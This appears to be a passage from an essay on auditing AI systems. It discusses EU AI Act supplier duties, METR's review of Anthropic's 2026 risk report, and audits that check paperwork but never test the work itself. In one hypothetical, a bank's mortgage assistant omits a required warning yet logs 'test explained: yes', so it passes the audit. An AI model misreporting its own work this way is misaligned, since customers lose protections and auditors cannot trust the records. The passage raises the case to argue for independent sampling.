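To close part of the gap, the Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This duty also covers open-source general-purpose models, but not other free, publicly available components. The 2026 amendments make breaches punishable by fines.

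Under a related rule, if the bank turned a general chat system into a credit assessor, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow some access for testing. But it would owe none of this under that rule if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the bank with all of the duties and much less of the evidence. The original provider might reasonably reply that it had never agreed to support credit decisions.

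The bank can best protect itself before it signs the contract. It could require the model company to report the exact model snapshot behind every answer, keep its own logs for as long as customers can complain, and hand them over within a fixed time. A small bank may have little power to negotiate these terms with a large AI company. In that case it could choose another supplier, or limit the assistant to questions whose answers the bank could explain from its own records.

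### A reviewer who saw more than the public

When a company won't publish its evidence, an outside reviewer can read it on the public's behalf. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to non-public material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

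METR found that the report failed to show the risk was very low, though it might really have been. METR's access to private material matters because a member of the public who noticed a gap in the report might have assumed that confidential evidence filled it. METR saw some of that evidence and still found the support inadequate.

METR (2026) published two versions of its review on the same page, the original and an update that took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An appendix describes how METR carried out the review and how the versions differ, so readers can follow how its assessment developed. But they can't read the confidential material, tell whether METR understood it correctly, or find out whether Anthropic had other documents that would have changed METR's assessment.

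A reviewer can reduce how much readers must take on trust by stating how far its conclusions depend on evidence they can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states near the beginning that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this too, but they know the published evidence is supposed to be enough, and they can criticise the report if it isn't.

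CK would be in much the same position if an authority examined Dun & Bradstreet's formula and told her it had to stay secret, but she would at least know that the authority had the legal power to demand the formula. METR has no such power and depends on companies' cooperation.

### Audits that test nothing

Good records and an outside auditor may still not be enough. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that as audits spread through British public life, auditors increasingly examined how organisations controlled their work and looked less at the work itself. Organisations responded by producing things that auditors could check. Verma and colleagues quote his earlier description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". Such an audit can reassure everybody without establishing whether the work is any good.

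The bank could easily pass an audit even though the customer never got her warning. Suppose the staff turn the lending committee's condition about explaining the test into a log field, "test explained", and the assistant fills it in from its stored notes. The same false note that made the assistant omit the warning also makes it enter "yes". An auditor then confirms that the field reads "yes" in all 10,000 records, that the hash chain is intact and that the committee's approval is on file, so the bank passes.

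A real example may be the Vienna city council's decision that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, even though a court had found the company's information inadequate and the company hadn't added to it. Anyone who compared CK's score with the decision to refuse her could have seen that something was wrong.

Defenders of this style of audit can reply that nobody has time to read 10,000 conversations, and that good controls prevent more mistakes than an inspector would ever find. Both points are fair, and an auditor should certainly test the controls. But it takes little time to read a few of the conversations as well. If one answer in ten lacks the warning, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains at least one such answer is

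1 − 0.9^30,

or about 96%. One person could read 30 mortgage answers in a morning.

Whether an audit gets this far depends largely on who does it. Verma and colleagues report that internal audits help developers improve their systems, but that outsiders don't regard them as independent and rarely learn the results. An external auditor also has an incentive to be lenient if the bank can replace her with a more agreeable one. Under the amended AI Act, when the AI Office is responsible for having a system assessed before it goes on the market, the Commission appoints the outside assessor and the system's provider pays. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the provider can't choose a lenient assessor. But according to the 2026 regulation, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessor, so a credit system can go into service on its provider's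 own assessment.

The auditor also needs access that the bank doesn't control. If the bank picks the 30 conversations, she sees only what the bank wanted her to read. She should draw the sample herself, compare it with copies from another source, and put her own questions to the assistant. The expert in Vienna sought similar access when he asked for a year's worth of other people's scores, because one score and one explanation can't show whether a company applied the same rule to everyone.

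Whoever inspects the record must know enough to use what they find. The Vienna court appointed an expert because it thought only a specialist could work out what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. An audit of the mortgage assistant would probably need both a lending specialist and someone who understands logs.

Finally, the auditor has to be able to refuse approval, and the refusal has to have consequences. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, American bank regulators combined several of these conditions under the name "effective challenge". They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get changes made, which they said depends on incentives, competence and influence. METR publicly refused to endorse Anthropic's argument, but it couldn't make the company change anything. The AI Office can order changes and impose fines. At the bank, an auditor who finds five answers without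 the warning in her sample of 30 should be able to stop the assistant from answering mortgage questions until someone fixes it. If she can only send a recommendation to the managers who launched the assistant, they can ignore it and leave the assistant running.
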